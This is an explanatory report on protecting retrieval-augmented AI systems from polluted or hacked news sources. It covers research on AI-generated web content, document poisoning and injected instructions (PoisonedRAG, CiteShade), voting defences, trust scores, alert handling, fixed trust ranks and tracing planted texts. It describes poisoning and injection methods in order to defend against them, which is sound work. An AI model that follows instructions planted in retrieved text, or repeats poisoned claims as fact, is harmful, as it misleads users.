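Search results can lose their independence even when nobody intends to deceive. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) simulates a web filling with AI-generated articles. The researchers used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. A small language model then combined pages from each set of ten into 20 new articles, as the operator of a cheap content site might do. The researchers added these articles one at a time and measured how many reached the top ten search results.

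When AI-generated articles made up 67% of the collection, they filled about 80% of the top ten search results. At 50% of the collection, they filled 68% of the top ten with a standard keyword search and 76% when a language model ranked the results. Yet the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with the keyword search and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model.

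The new articles summarised real search results and were correct more often than the original pages (67% compared with 52%), which helps explain why accuracy stayed stable. However, the system's sources became less independent, because about eight of the ten documents it read were rewritten versions of the original pages. If one of those originals contained a false statement, several results might repeat it in different words, and a program that counted documents would count the repetition as corroboration. An operator who monitored only the accuracy of answers would not notice this risk.

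In a second test, the researchers added articles in which a model had replaced facts with plausible errors. When these articles made up 67% of the collection, they filled 19% of the top ten results with the keyword search but less than 0.1% with the language model. Even with the keyword search, the answering model almost never cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not simulate expert manipulation of search rankings or test a live search engine. The language model's success may also depend on how clumsy the false articles were, so the result may not hold for a well-written false story from a respected newspaper.

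### Answering from each document separately

A RAG system normally gives the model all the retrieved documents at once, so one persuasive document can influence how the model reads the rest. Giri and colleagues describe an alternative called RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024. It generates a separate answer from each document and combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one document.

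A simple vote shows how such a method can offer a guarantee. Suppose the system reads ten documents about a bank. It concludes from seven that the bank is open, from one that it has collapsed, and nothing from the other two. If an attacker replaced two of the seven, the vote would be 5 to 3 and the correct answer would still win. Replacing three would produce a tie. The correct answer is therefore guaranteed to survive the corruption of any two documents, whatever the attacker writes in them.

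The guarantee covers a set number of documents, but an attacker may control a source that supplies many of them. If all seven articles came from one agency, a single break-in could change all seven votes. Zou and colleagues planted five false texts per question in their *PoisonedRAG* experiments, so a system that read only five documents could read nothing but false ones. The system should group documents by origin before it counts them. It should also count the documents the model read rather than the outlets its answer cites, because Guo's *CiteShade* attack makes a model attribute false claims to honest sources.

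Generating separate answers takes more computation, and Giri and colleagues note that such defences often have to generate several answers per question or make assumptions about the whole collection. These defences also seem poorly suited to questions that no single document can answer. For example, if one article names a company's owner and another reports that person's arrest without mentioning the company, neither article alone shows whether the company's owner has been arrested.

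### A trust score for retrieved documents

Giri and colleagues' own proposal, the *Evaluation Agent* of August 2026, leaves the search and the answering model as they are and scores the result. It calculates

$$T = 0.40F + 0.35C + 0.25(1-P)$$

where $F$ measures how well the documents support the answer, $C$ how consistent the documents are with one another, and $P$ how likely it is that someone has tampered with them. The system flags an answer if $T$ is below 0.5. Because $P$ can lower the score by at most 0.25, the agent also reduces $T$ by up to 40% when $P$ is above 0.7. In the researchers' example, $P$ is 0.9 and $T$ would be 0.59, but the reduction brings it to 0.43 and the answer is flagged.

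In the main test, 15 of 100 samples were poisoned. The agent judged 91% of the samples correctly, compared with 85% for a system that simply trusted everything. It raised no false alarms but caught only 6 of the 15 poisoned samples. Separate tests of each kind of attack gave very different results:

| Change to the document | Poisoned samples caught, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Added instruction to the model | 15 |
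| Added contradictory statement | 8 |
| Misleading qualification | 3 |
| Replaced name or number | 0 |

The change from "12 deaths" to "120 deaths" belongs in the last row. The agent did better on such changes in a second collection, which contained 40 rules for writing secure software. It caught 58% of the changes there because the altered values conflicted with other rules, but about 7 in 10 of its alarms in that test were false. Comparing sources can expose a changed figure only if another document contains the correct one.

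The agent also did worse with other models and data. Its accuracy was 71% with a model that wrote longer and more cautious answers, and 73% on a different set of questions. Trusting everything would have given 85%. Each check added about 15 seconds without a graphics processor. The researchers conclude that detecting changed names and numbers requires outside knowledge, and they acknowledge that their attacks followed simple rules. They didn't test whether the answering model would have based its answers on the false information.

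This formula would handle a corrupted news agency badly. Suppose five newspapers reprint a false dispatch and the model repeats it accurately. The documents support the answer ($F = 1$), they agree with each other ($C = 1$), and the ordinary newspaper prose looks harmless ($P = 0.1$). The score is then 0.975, close to the maximum. If one honest newspaper contradicted the dispatch, the score would probably fall. The agent, like truth discovery methods, needs a way to identify which documents are copies.

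### A true story that nobody else has

A newspaper's biggest stories often begin as *exclusives*, reports that no other outlet has. At first, comparing sources can't distinguish a true exclusive from a story made up by a hacker, because both are surprising and come from one publisher. Truth discovery can favour one reliable source over several that contradict it, but an exclusive may have no other claims to compare it with.

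Silence from other outlets counts against a story only if they would have confirmed it by now had it been true. In the earlier example of the collapsed bank, a reader who allowed for the risk of a hack was 64% sure that the report was true. Let $k$ be the chance that another outlet would have confirmed a true report by now, and assume that nobody would independently confirm a false one. If no confirmation has appeared, the odds that the report is true become

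$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (1-k)$$

With invented values for $k$, and the same starting confidence for each story, the results differ widely:

| Story and time without confirmation | Chance of confirmation by then if true | Confidence that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed bank, one hour | 30% | 55% |
| Collapsed bank, one day | 95% | 8% |
| Secret memo that only one reporter has seen, one day | 5% | 63% |

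Other reporters can check a reported bank collapse by visiting the bank, calling the regulator or talking to customers, so a day of silence is strong evidence against the report. Silence is weaker evidence against a story based on a government memo, because other reporters can't check a memo they haven't seen. A system that rejected every story still unconfirmed after a day would catch most false reports of bank collapses, but it would also suppress much true investigative reporting. Li, Gao and colleagues note that when sources specialise in different fields, support from only a few of them should not make a claim less believable. For example, a sports website's silence about a government memo isn't evidence against the story.

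Later articles that only repeat a newspaper's exclusive do not corroborate it. The sentence "The newspaper reports that the bank has collapsed" would be accurate even if a hacker had written the original story. If the story is based on a memo, a second reporter who has seen the memo or an official who confirms its contents could corroborate it. An official's denial has less value when the memo implicates that official in wrongdoing.

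If the newspaper's editor confirms by phone that the staff published the story about the bank, the operator can largely rule out an outside hacker without consulting another outlet. In the original example, where an attacker was responsible for nearly all the false reports, confidence in the story would rise from 64% to about 99%. The call would not rule out an honest mistake, a dishonest reporter or an owner who had ordered the story.

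## What to do when an alert fires

A phone call to the editor can show whether the staff published a suspicious story, but reaching someone may take hours. Users will keep asking questions in the meantime, so the operator has to decide how to treat the source before getting an answer. The options range from adding a warning to removing everything the source has supplied. Most alerts are probably false, and more severe responses do more damage in those cases, though they protect users better when the source really is compromised.

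### The Fast Company break-in

On Sunday 25 September 2022, a hacker got into the content management system of Fast Company, an American business magazine, and put obscene and racist messages on its homepage. Staff restored the site after two hours, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Fast Company disables website after cyberattack results in ‘vile’ push alerts, posts* (2022). On Tuesday evening, readers who followed the magazine on Apple News received two similar messages as push notifications.

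The hacker reportedly posted an article on the site claiming that several accounts, including an administrator's, had the same "ridiculously easy" default password. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the hacker apparently used this access to obtain Apple News API keys, codes that let a publisher's software send material directly to the app. Restoring a homepage doesn't cancel copied keys, which may explain how the hacker could attack again.

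Apple disabled Fast Company's Apple News channel and announced this on Twitter early the next morning. Fast Company also suspended the feed, according to iMore's *Hack sees offensive notifications sent to Fast Company Apple News followers* (2022). It shut down its website for eight days while it investigated. Apple News had 125 million monthly users in early 2020, but BNN Bloomberg's *Apple News Users Receive Obscene Alerts After Fast Company Hack* reports that it was unclear how many received the notifications.

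Suspension was clearly justified because the magazine had obviously lost control of its channel. But the two notifications went out about a minute apart, so only an automatic check could have stopped the second. An attack on the magazine's website had been visible on its homepage two days earlier. An aggregator that responded by distrusting everything under the magazine's name could have held the notifications for approval and blocked both.

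In its statement, Apple did not explain how it learned of the hack. It is unclear whether any AI company, search engine or news aggregator automatically monitors its sources for signs of compromise. The case shows only that an aggregator can cut off a publisher quickly once it knows of a problem.

### Why most alerts are false

Because compromises are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. If an operator has 1,000 sources and 2 are compromised in a given month, a detector that catches 95% of compromised sources will flag 1.9 of them on average. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998, it will raise about 10 false alerts, so only about 2 of the 12 alerts will be real.

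An operator who suspended every flagged source would suspend about ten honest sources a month to stop two compromised ones. This is worthwhile only if leaving a compromised source in place does more than about five times as much harm as suspending an honest one. That may be true for a medical service but is less likely for a general news assistant, especially if the suspended newspaper is the only one covering its town.

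A second detector can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes. The figures in the table are for a second detector with the same error rates as the first.

| Rule for raising an alert | Real alerts a month | False alerts a month | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector fires | 1.9 | 10.0 | 16% |
| At least one of two fires, independent errors | 2.0 | 19.9 | 9% |
| Both fire, independent errors | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95% |
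| Both fire, half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second | 1.8 | 5.0 | 27% |

Two detectors often raise false alarms together because they react to the same innocent event. During an earthquake, for example, alarms for volume and style may both go off although nobody has attacked the newspaper. A style alarm and a new domain registration are less likely to have a common innocent cause. Asking a language model to check its own judgement adds little, because a model tends to miss the same errors again (Shkolnikov, 2026, *Composable Trust for Language Models*).

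The figure of 1.8 real alerts is also optimistic because it depends on the detectors' misses being independent too. A careful intruder who imitates the house style and changes few facts could evade both. A mild response therefore makes sense when one detector fires, and suspension only when both do.

### Responses from a label to suspension

The mildest response is to keep using the source and add a warning to its stories. A specific warning, such as "hackers may have controlled this site since Sunday", is probably better than a general one. In Bronder's experiment, adding an "unchecked" label and other cautions did not stop a model from accepting false codes. The system can also tell users which source made a claim instead of stating it as fact. Shkolnikov's system did this in 23 of 25 cases where only a web page supplied the fact, while the same model without the added safeguards never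 did. But attributing a claim to Fast Company does little to protect a reader who trusts Fast Company.

The operator can also lower the source's weight in the search results. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple form of weighting. They multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a number for its type of source:

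$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ the document and $\lambda(s_d)$ the reliability prior for its type of source. The chosen priors are 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A newspaper article with a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.60 and rank above a blog post with a similarity of 0.9, which would score 0.45.

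The test collection had 120 health documents, 10 of which contained deliberately misleading claims. For each of ten questions, the system picked 15 candidates by similarity and kept the five with the highest weighted scores. The share of results relevant to the topic rose from 48% to 72%, but the number of hostile documents fell only from 16 of 50 results (32%) to 14 (28%). On two questions, it rose from one to two. With so few questions, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not test its statistical significance.

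The hostile documents in this test had the low weights given to AI-generated or user-written text. Such documents were harder to suppress when the researchers labeled them as a more reliable type. Articles from a hacked newspaper don't need a false label, because they do come from an established news source.

An operator responding to an alert needs a separate weight for each source, because lowering the weight for "established news" would penalise every newspaper. The researchers' rule for updating weights would also be slow. It subtracts 0.025 for each hostile document, so a newspaper's weight would take 14 such documents to fall from 0.75 to 0.40, the weight for user-written text. In their test, no weight fell at all, even though the rule had access to the correct labels.

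Even a large cut to a source's weight may achieve little if no other source covers the story. A false report of a bank's collapse could still reach the model at half its usual weight if it is the only article on the subject.

Requiring a second source deals with this problem. The system keeps using the flagged newspaper for ordinary news but does not repeat a startling claim until an independent source confirms it. At about three startling claims per source a month, as in the earlier example, the 12 flagged sources would produce about 36 a month, which is few enough to check. Users of the ten honest sources would notice little difference. The main drawback is that the system would hold back true exclusives, perhaps for weeks. For a single alert with about a 1-in-6 chance of being real, this is probably the best default.

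A delay is useful when nobody else is likely to confirm a story soon but its publisher might quickly withdraw it. The operator can hold the flagged source's startling items for an hour, or hold every item if the alert is serious. The delay needs an end point and a rule for what happens then. Otherwise, the system will release a false story just because nobody could be reached to check it.

Suspending a source is appropriate when independent signals point to a break-in or the source itself announces one. The suspension should cover the website, newsletter, app feed and social media accounts, since the hacker may have access to more than one. The system can usually keep using articles it saved before the break-in, but it shouldn't fetch them again from the live site, where the hacker may have altered them. The operator still needs to let the source's explanation through. Fast Company continued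 to publish on its social media accounts while its website was down, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, and a system that blocked everything under its name would have missed its statements about the attack.

### Why fixed trust ranks can protect the wrong source

Some systems assign a permanent level of trust to each route by which text arrives. Shkolnikov's system has four levels, with the operator's instructions ranked highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents, and finally web pages and the results of other tools. Anything the system derives from several inputs gets the lowest rank among them. A separate program, which is not a language model, decides which instruction to follow and whether to carry out an action.

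This gives strong protection against low-ranked text. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which low-ranked text could change the task or authorise an action. The protection against misleading answers is weaker, and he could only measure how often it worked. A Gemma model resisted 94% of injected instructions with the full system and 27% without it. It also kept out 82% of planted false facts, compared with 67% without the system, but there were too few cases to rule out chance as the reason for that difference.

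When two sources disagreed, the full system followed the higher-ranked one in all 40 test cases. This is a good result only if the higher-ranked source is right. Suppose a news agency's feed arrives as retrieved documents, and hackers use it to announce that Poland is mobilising. The defence ministry denies this on its website, which arrives as a lower-ranked web page. Under its instructions, the system would state the agency's version and disregard the ministry's, so it would repeat the false story despite the denial.

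Shkolnikov acknowledges that a retrieved document can be wrong. His guarantee covers the actions the system takes, not the truth of its answers, and it assumes that the operator who assigns the ranks is uncompromised. Fixed ranks are therefore useful for deciding who may give the system orders, but to decide which report to believe, the operator needs ranks that can fall when an alert fires.

In his design, a detector may lower the rank of a piece of text but can never raise it. Only an authority outside the content stream can raise it, using a token that cannot be forged within the content, so an intruder could not restore a source's rank by publishing a message claiming that the problem was over.

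### Alerts that an attacker provokes

An attacker can exploit an alert system by setting it off on purpose. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "Nuisance" adversary, who may keep raising intrusion alarms until administrators ignore or disable them, and then begin a different attack. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) applies the idea to text classifiers. The attacker makes the attack detector raise false alarms while the classifier it protects keeps working correctly, so that human moderators find nothing wrong and stop trusting the detector. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) notes that people have manipulated email spam filters in this way for years.

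In the example with 1,000 sources, 20 provoked false alerts a month would raise the total from 12 to 32 and cut the share of real alerts from 16% to 6%. If each alert takes two hours to investigate, the monthly work grows from about 24 hours to 64. A tired reviewer who has just dismissed 15 false alarms may dismiss a real one too.

The attacker may also want to silence an honest newspaper. People could send the operator complaints about invented errors in the newspaper's articles, or a network of propaganda sites could contradict its coverage so that it seems to disagree with everyone else. If the operator's crawler saves reader comments with the articles, someone could post comments that set off the style monitor. None of this requires access to the newspaper's systems. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) finds that false reports to a platform are especially harmful when they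 are numerous and varied, or when acting on one takes substantial resources. A rule that automatically suspends any flagged source therefore makes false reports more useful to an attacker.

The operator can reduce the risk of acting on faked evidence by considering who could have produced it. An outsider can send complaints or publish contradictions, but normally can't put a false story on a newspaper's front page. Evidence that outsiders can easily fake should lead to a human review and, at most, a mild temporary response. Suspension should require evidence from the source's own output, its registration records or its staff. Recording how often each complainant has been right also helps.

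Suspending a hacked newspaper doesn't help if the hacker's goal is to silence it. Someone with a stolen login could post an obscene message on election day so that every aggregator suspends the site. Suspending it would still be right, but a short suspension would help the hacker less than a long one. Even requiring a second source could suit a minister who wants to keep a damaging exclusive out of chatbot answers for a few days. A person should therefore review any restriction on an important exclusive within hours.

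### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

If a false story has already reached users, the operator has to find the document that caused the wrong answer. Guo's test removes the documents behind an answer one at a time. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, developed a method called RAGOrigin that also searches documents the model did not read on that occasion. It starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

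1. Rank the stored texts by their similarity to the question and divide them into groups of five.
2. Give the model one group at a time, starting with the most similar, and ask the question again. Stop when half of the groups tested no longer produce the wrong answer.
3. Score each text in the tested groups on its similarity to the question, on how well a second model can predict the question from it, and on how strongly it leads that model to the wrong answer. Put the three scores on a common scale and average them.
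4. Use a clustering program to divide the texts into two groups by score, and flag the group with the higher average.

Looking beyond the first group matters because an attacker may have planted more texts than the model read. If the operator deletes only the top five results, other planted texts can move up and produce the same answer again. In a test limited to the top results, the method missed 35% to 80% of planted texts for six of nine attacks.

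The full method missed less than 1% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones, across five collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The nine attacks succeeded on 69% to 100% of the chosen questions without a defence, and on at most 1% after the researchers removed the flagged texts. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a powerful server.

These results are impressive, but the method works only after someone notices that an answer is wrong, which is often the hardest part with news. It also divides the texts into two groups every time, so it would flag some texts even if nobody had planted anything. To guard against this, the researchers ask the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the model, and this check identified 97% of such errors. The check can't distinguish a hacker's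 lie from a newspaper's honest mistake, because both come from the documents.

The method gives an attacker another way to silence an honest source. Someone could report a correct answer as wrong, and RAGOrigin would look for the documents that support that answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that false reports could get harmless documents removed, and recommend that a person verify the findings. The operator should at least read the flagged article and compare it with other accounts before deleting it.

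### Clearing stored copies

One false article is a reason to examine everything else that arrived from the same source while the intruder had access. If a newspaper publishes 50 articles a day and the intruder had access for eight days, the operator has to set aside 400 articles. If the system split each article into ten passages, the search index contains about 4,000 entries from that period. The operator can find them quickly only if each entry is labeled with its source and arrival time. Without those labels, deleting the original articles could leave the passages in the index.

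The suspect period should begin with the earliest evidence of the attacker's access, which may be well before the first false story, as was probably the case at the Polish Press Agency. Quarantining articles from that period is safer than deleting them at once, because investigators may need them and most are probably genuine.

Besides the index, the operator may need to clear saved web pages, summaries, finished answers and notes from earlier conversations. Chen and colleagues' tests of outdated copies suggest that a deleted story can survive in a cache for a day or more. The operator should stop collecting new material from the compromised site before clearing the old copies, or a crawler may fetch the false article again. As a final test, the operator can ask the original question in several ways. If the system saved the documents used for each answer, the operator can also send a correction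 to the users who received the false story.

A false story in a model's training data is much harder to remove. An index stores each passage separately, but training adjusts many of the same numbers, called *weights*, in response to every document, so no single weight contains the false story. Deleting the article from the training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods for tracing bad training data typically require access to the model's weights or to the calculations that adjust them. A company that rents a model normally has access to neither.

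The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model from a version saved before the false material went in, but this can be very expensive. Developers can instead continue training the model on correct statements, though it may then answer one wording of a question correctly and another with the old false claim. For most factual errors, it is easier to give the model a correct document when someone asks about the subject, and to leave the false material out of the next model's training data. To leave it out, developers need a record of which articles from which sources went into each training run.

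### When to trust the source again

Fast Company's homepage was already back to normal when the hacker struck again. A working homepage is therefore poor evidence that the problem is over. Infosecurity Magazine reported just after the attack that it was unclear when, or even whether, Apple would reinstate the magazine's channel. Clear rules in advance would help both the operator and the publisher. For a source that was hacked, reasonable ones are:

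1. A person approves the return after speaking to the publisher through contact details recorded before the attack. An email from the newspaper's own account is not enough, because the hacker may have sent it.
2. The publisher explains how the intruder got in and confirms that it has closed that route. This includes replacing passwords and publishing keys, and revoking any certificate whose key the intruder could use.
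3. The publisher lists the false and altered items, as far as it can identify them, and the operator removes these from every store.
4. The source passes a new accuracy check.
5. The source returns in stages, with a second source required for startling claims at first.

For the accuracy check, the operator could examine 100 new claims and accept the source if no more than 5 are wrong. A source at its usual 2% error rate would pass about 98% of the time, while one at 10% would pass about 6% of the time. But an intruder who still had access could pass the check by publishing nothing false for a few days, so it is useful only alongside evidence that the publisher has shut the intruder out.

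Other kinds of compromise need different rules. If a dishonest employee was responsible, the publisher has to identify them and revoke their access. A newspaper with a new owner can keep its place while the operator measures its accuracy again, but its old record should count for less. If a stranger has bought a lapsed domain, the new site should start with no record, however respected the previous publisher was. Good behaviour may eventually earn the site its own reputation, but it can't restore the previous publisher's.

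If the alert was false, the operator should restore the source at once and remove the alert from its record. At a false-alarm rate of 1% a month, about one honest source in nine would receive at least one false alert a year. If each alert permanently lowered a source's weight, honest sources would gradually lose influence because of the detector's mistakes.
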